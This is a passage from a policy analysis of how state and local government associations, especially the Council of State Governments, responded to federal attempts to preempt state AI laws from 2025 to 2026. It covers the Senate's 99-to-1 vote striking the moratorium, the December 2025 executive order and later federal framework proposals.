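Blackburn abandoned the deal on Monday night, less than 24 hours after making it. She said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most." According to Cantwell's office, Blackburn then approached Cantwell about a joint amendment to strike the whole provision. Cantwell had already filed one with Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat. Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, joined them.

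The vote came after 4 a.m. on Tuesday, July 1. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025) lists the compromise as withdrawn and the amendment to strike as adopted, 99 to 1. Cruz himself voted to strike. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, a Republican who opposed the wider budget bill, voted to keep the provision.

The tally understates support for the moratorium in the Senate. Four Republicans were on record against it by Monday night: Blackburn, Collins, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus joined them, there would be a 51-vote majority to strike it. Once the result was clear, other Republicans had little reason to defend a provision that many of their own governors opposed.

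By the same count, if Blackburn had kept to the deal and no other Republican had changed sides, the vote to strike the moratorium could have been 50 to 50, and an amendment fails on a tie. Cruz said the deal would have "passed easily." That was probably too confident, but it might well have passed. Hours before the vote, Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and opposed the moratorium, also thought it might survive (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

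The Senate passed the budget bill later that day by 51 votes to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. The House agreed to the Senate's version on July 3, and President Trump signed it on July 4 without the moratorium.

### Did the associations change the result?

Some of the associations took credit. NCSL thanked the Senate "for listening to NCSL's call." In a November statement, NASCIO (2025) said that it and other state and local associations had shared their concerns about the moratorium, "and Congress agreed." Congress did what the associations had asked, but their requests may not have been the reason.

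The public record shows little sign that the June letter had any influence. Cantwell, who led the opposition, had good reason to publicize support from state and local officials. In the floor speech reproduced in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Shines a Light on the Ugly in Republicans’ Big Beautiful Bill*, she entered letters from the attorneys general and seventeen Republican governors into the record but did not mention the associations' letter. Her staff also published two lists of ten opponents each. NCSL came first on the earlier list. The later one, the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*, came out after the June letter and quoted none of its signatories. The governors' letter was more useful for persuading Republican senators than one from association executives.

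Blackburn's reversal probably decided the matter, so what changed her mind is a better test of the letter's influence. She had opposed the moratorium well before June 26, and on June 18 she and Cantwell had appeared with the attorneys general of their two states to argue against it. Tennessee's governor, Bill Lee, signed the Republican governors' letter. Between Sunday night and Monday night, child safety groups also told her that her exemptions would fail. If the associations' letter influenced her, it did not stop her from making a deal that would have preempted state AI laws for five years.

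Senator Marsha Blackburn used one of the associations' arguments, that states had acted where Congress had not, but drew a different conclusion from it. Many other opponents had also used that argument. In *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), from her office, she said that states must be free to protect people "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and online privacy. She objected to preemption without a federal replacement, whereas CSG and its partners had asked Congress to oppose preemption of AI policy altogether.

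Texas legislator Giovanni Capriglione took his objections directly to Senator John Cornyn and to Cruz's staff, and members of CSG and its partner associations may have made similar calls that left no public record. The letter added counties, cities and their managers to a coalition whose better-known members were governors, legislators and attorneys general. This may have made it harder to present the opposition as a partisan campaign, as Cruz tried to do when he blamed the defeat on China, California's Democratic governor and "radical left-wing groups."

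The associations got their first request, the removal of the moratorium, but no commitment against later preemption. Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House committee where the moratorium began, promised to keep trying. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* quotes him as saying, "hopefully we're gonna have to have state preemption in the end."

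## The executive order and new preemption bills, July 2025 to December 2026

### CSG's survey of state AI laws

CSG published its main research on AI in November 2025, as Congress was again considering preemption. The report was the third in the 50-State Scan series. It counted 252 AI measures that states and territories had proposed that year and found that all but 12 states had enacted an AI law, according to GovTech's *On AI, States Generally Seek Innovation With Protection*.

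Other counts are about four times as high. The Spokesman-Review cited an NCSL figure of more than 1,000 bills to regulate AI in the 2025 sessions. According to StateScoop's *States are racing to legislate AI as the tech outpaces federal action*, CSG's researchers also wrote that states had introduced thousands of AI bills since ChatGPT's release in 2022, so they probably used a narrower definition for their own count. In a social media post, the Council of State Governments (2025) described the Scan as an analysis of legislation "aimed at supporting the development and innovation of the AI sector," which would leave out many bills that only restrict AI.

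That explanation is incomplete because the Scan also discusses a North Carolina bill against rent-setting algorithms and a North Dakota law requiring disclaimers on political media that use AI to impersonate someone. In any case, citing 252 as the total number of state AI bills understates how many proposals companies have to track.

The Scan also compares states on seven "State AI Competitiveness Indicators." Six measure business and infrastructure: leading AI firms, venture capital, data centers, electricity generation, cloud capacity and the share of jobs that require AI skills. The seventh is the introduction of legislation to support AI development, so a state looks more competitive for introducing such bills, whether or not they pass or help any company. Because the index already counts supportive legislation as an advantage, it cannot show that state laws help the industry.

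TECNA, an industry group, made the opposite assumption. Its paper *AI Is Fueling Jobs, Investment and Growth Across All 50 States* labels the states with the most AI bills "legal risk hotspots," but two of them, Texas and Illinois, are also among the paper's leading states for new data centers. Large states tend to have more bills and more investment, so the rankings don't show whether one affects the other. A better test would compare investment in similar states before and after one of them passed a law.

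Utah's regulatory relief program is more direct evidence that a state law can help AI companies. It gives companies temporary exemptions from existing laws so they can test AI products while sharing data with the state and consulting experts. In a recap of a 2025 meeting, CSG West (2025) described one resulting project, in which dental hygienists used AI to detect gum disease in underserved populations. But the program helps companies by relaxing other state rules, so it provides little evidence about the effect of laws that restrict AI.

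The Scan advised each state to choose its own approach, because an AI initiative that succeeds in one state may fail in another. This is a good argument for letting states run different training programs or pilot projects, but a weaker one for letting them set different rules on testing a model sold nationwide.

### The attempt to use the defense bill

In November 2025, House Republicans considered adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets military policy. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that they were again circulating language to block state enforcement. President Trump supported them, calling for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes."

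Unlike the budget bill, the defense bill was not subject to the Byrd Rule, so supporters did not have to present preemption as a condition on spending. But they would need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, including some from Democrats.

State officials objected again. Nearly 300 state legislators signed a letter of "strong opposition," according to Pluribus News' *State legislators say AI preemption would stifle policy innovation*. In another letter, 36 state attorneys general argued that states had already passed laws against AI scams, deepfakes and algorithmic rent-setting, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*.

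CSG does not appear to have taken a public position on the defense bill. Its partner NASCIO (2025) wrote to congressional leaders on its own on November 26. Its main example was that 45 states had criminalized AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Whether preemption threatened those laws depended on the wording, since the House moratorium in May had exempted provisions with criminal penalties.

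NASCIO also objected to preemption "before a federal framework is even in place," which suggests that it might accept some preemption afterward. But its closing request, like the June letter, made no exception. It asked Congress to reject preemption of state action on AI in the defense bill "or any other legislative vehicle."

Congress passed the defense bill without the provision. Hayden (2026) noted in *Patchwork or Consensus?* that this was the second failed attempt to preempt state AI laws through legislation.

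### The executive order of December 11

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order that directed federal agencies to try to block state AI laws by suing states and cutting their funding. He had already considered both measures, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025).

The order relied on lawsuits, grants and agency rules, because a president cannot make a statute alone and so cannot repeal a state law by executive order. Every state AI law in force on December 10 was still in force on December 12.

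The executive order told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force can argue that a state law conflicts with existing federal law or unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce. The first argument is hard to make against most AI laws because Congress has passed no general AI law for them to conflict with. The second became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, even though most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. A state AI law that treats local and outside companies alike would have a similar defense.

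The order also told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws and withhold some BEAD money from states that had them. DC Journal's *AI Regulatory Governance in 2026* explained that this applied to "non-deployment" funds, the money left after a state has paid to build its broadband networks. Other agencies were to consider giving discretionary grants only to states that had no such laws or agreed not to enforce them.

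This condition resembles Cruz's broadband condition from June 2025, but without an act of Congress. An agency needs authority from Congress to attach a condition to a grant, and the 2021 law that created BEAD did not mention state AI regulation. A state that lost money would therefore have a strong case, but it might have to wait for the money during the lawsuit, and a small state may prefer to change its law.

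Finally, the order asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when its powers preempt state laws that require AI systems to alter truthful answers. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, has opposed each federal preemption effort since the order. The title of Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) summarizes EPIC's legal position. EPIC is right about the president, but agency rules can preempt state law if Congress has given the agency that power. The FCC's power over AI models is doubtful because its main job is to regulate communications networks.

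Six months after the order, much of this work had not been done. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that favors free enterprise, reported in June that Commerce had published neither its list of onerous laws nor its notice on broadband funds. The FCC was waiting for that list, and the FTC had not issued its statement. Meanwhile, states were passing more AI laws, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

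The administration also put political pressure on Republicans in Florida and Utah, as MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* reported. This pressure required no legal authority and could stop a bill before there was a law to challenge in court.

### The December statement

CSG responded to the order on December 19 in a joint statement with NCSL, the National League of Cities, the US Conference of Mayors and NASCIO. NCSL had not signed the June letter. The National Association of Counties and the International City/County Management Association had signed that letter but did not sign the December statement. The December group was smaller but had a stronger claim to represent state governments, because it included the main association of state legislatures.

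In a text published by NASCIO, the associations objected that the order ignored years of state work, created uncertainty about federal funding and could lead to "costly litigation." They were right about the funding, since in June 2026 there was still no official list of the states whose laws put their broadband money at risk.

The associations also warned that the order risked "weakening protections for Americans." This was less certain, because the order did not suspend any state law. Protections would weaken if a court struck down a law or if a state gave one up to keep a grant.

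The risk also varied by subject. The associations put protecting children first among the aims of state AI laws. The order asked White House advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt many state AI laws but spare those on child safety and on states' own purchase and use of AI. These exceptions applied only to the proposed law, not to the litigation task force or the funding conditions. Child safety laws were therefore safer than Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which the order criticized by name, but not fully protected.

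The statement was more conciliatory than the June letter. CSG and its partners asked Trump to reconsider and to work with states and local governments on "a strong, unified framework." They did not repeat their demand that Congress oppose all future preemption. They also agreed that "global competitiveness matters," one of the main arguments for preemption, but said cooperation was the best way to achieve it.

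CSG may have softened its position, but the change of audience is a simpler explanation. The June letter asked Congress to delete a provision before a vote. By December Trump had signed the order, so the associations had to ask for a different approach, though none withdrew the earlier demand.

"Unified framework" could mean a federal floor, a single national standard written with advice from states, or coordination between governments without a new federal statute.

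The choice matters most to states with strict rules. California could keep its rules under a federal floor but would lose them under a single national standard. The associations wanted national policy to respect "states' rights," which counts against a single standard, but they did not choose between the other two options.

NCSL has taken a clearer position on preemption. Its *Policy Directives and Resolutions* (2026) contains a draft AI policy for the group's July 2026 summit. The draft "strongly opposes any attempt" to preempt state AI laws but, like NCSL's 2025 testimony, asks for a federal floor. It calls for savings clauses, provisions in a federal law that preserve state laws. It also supports federally required risk evaluations of the most advanced AI systems before release, in coordination with state authorities.

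The NCSL draft shows how the June and December requests can be consistent. An association can reject all preemption and still want a national framework if that framework is a floor. NASCIO's preference for a "layered, collaborative approach" suggests a similar position, though NASCIO did not specify what the federal layer should contain. In January 2026 its executive director, Doug Robinson, again called for "a collaborative model," according to Route Fifty's *AI preemption 'top of mind' for state, local tech leaders* (2026). CSG has not published a comparable explanation, and signing a statement with NCSL does not commit it to NCSL's policy.

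The associations' other request was for an Intergovernmental AI Working Group to identify areas where state experience could inform national policy. They did not say who would belong to it, what powers it would have or when it should report. The group would have had little influence if agencies could ignore it. The associations could have asked, for example, that Commerce consult the group before calling a state's law onerous.

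### The White House framework and the Great American AI Act

After the 2025 defeats, some supporters of preemption also made requests narrower than the ten-year moratorium. In January, R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) asked Congress to preempt "certain" state laws temporarily while it developed a lasting national framework. This would still have removed state rules before Congress had agreed on their replacement.

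On the same day, January 28, a committee of the Republican-led Kansas House introduced a resolution against preemption. The Kansas Legislature's *House Resolution No. 6023* (2026) argued that preemption would intrude on powers that the Tenth Amendment reserves to the states. That argument is weak against an act of Congress, because Congress can regulate interstate commerce, but stronger against an executive order.

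The White House published its framework for a federal law on March 20, 2026. It called on Congress to preempt state safety and discrimination rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026). Technology companies and venture capitalists praised it, while legislators in states with leading AI laws objected. Hayden reported that the administration singled out Colorado's AI Act and New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of advanced models. The National Governors Association was concerned about centralizing AI regulation, according to the National Law Review.

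Senator Marsha Blackburn, whose withdrawal from the 2025 compromise had helped defeat the moratorium, released the first bill text for a federal framework. MultiState described the proposal as wide-ranging, covering consumer safety, protections for children, online platform liability and intellectual property. Blackburn had argued in July 2025 that Congress should protect people before it preempted the states, and her text at least proposed such protections.

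In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had called the moratorium a stopgap, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reported that the draft would also write existing federal AI programs into law. State legislators feared that they would again lose the power to address AI's worst effects, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026).

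The draft's effect depends on which laws it covers and how long it lasts. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) described it as preempting state laws "related to AI development." That wording would probably cover California's SB 53, which requires AI companies to disclose safety testing. It would less clearly cover a law on how a landlord or school uses AI. Colorado's original AI Act regulated both developers and users, so a court might have had to decide which of the act's duties survived.

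CSG could accept this three-year limit under its 2016 principles if it thought the national interest was at risk, but it would have to oppose the limit under the June letter. NCSL would object under its draft policy unless the act let states keep enforcing their stricter laws.

### Anthropic's bill and the Colorado case

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that the AI developer Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill's wording would have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

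The bill would have let the federal government block an AI model, but only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. States would therefore have given up some of their own rules in return for a federal power that might rarely be used. Whether that was a good exchange depended on which state laws the bill displaced, and Anthropic planned to rewrite that part of the bill.

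Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* reported that Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by late October and described a court fight over Colorado's law as the test case. A ruling against Colorado would not by itself invalidate other states' laws, although other courts could adopt its reasoning. If Colorado won, Congress could still preempt the law later.

### CSG's silence on the 2026 proposals

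The December statement is CSG's last known national position on AI preemption. CSG has no known position on the White House framework, Blackburn's text, the Great American AI Act, Anthropic's bill or the Colorado case. NCSL, NGA and individual legislators raised objections in 2026, but they did not speak for CSG.

CSG's procedures may be part of the reason. NCSL uses policy directives to tell the federal government what state legislatures want, while CSG's comparable work offers policies for states to adopt, according to MultiState's *AI Takes Center Stage at State Legislative Gatherings*. But parts of CSG do take positions on federal policy. Its Midwestern Legislative Conference met in Saint Paul from August 30 to September 2, 2026, and the conference's *Resolution on Future of Federal Investments in State-Led Literacy Programs* (2026) addressed federal grants for teaching children to read.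 CSG could use a similar resolution to say whether it would accept a federal floor for AI.
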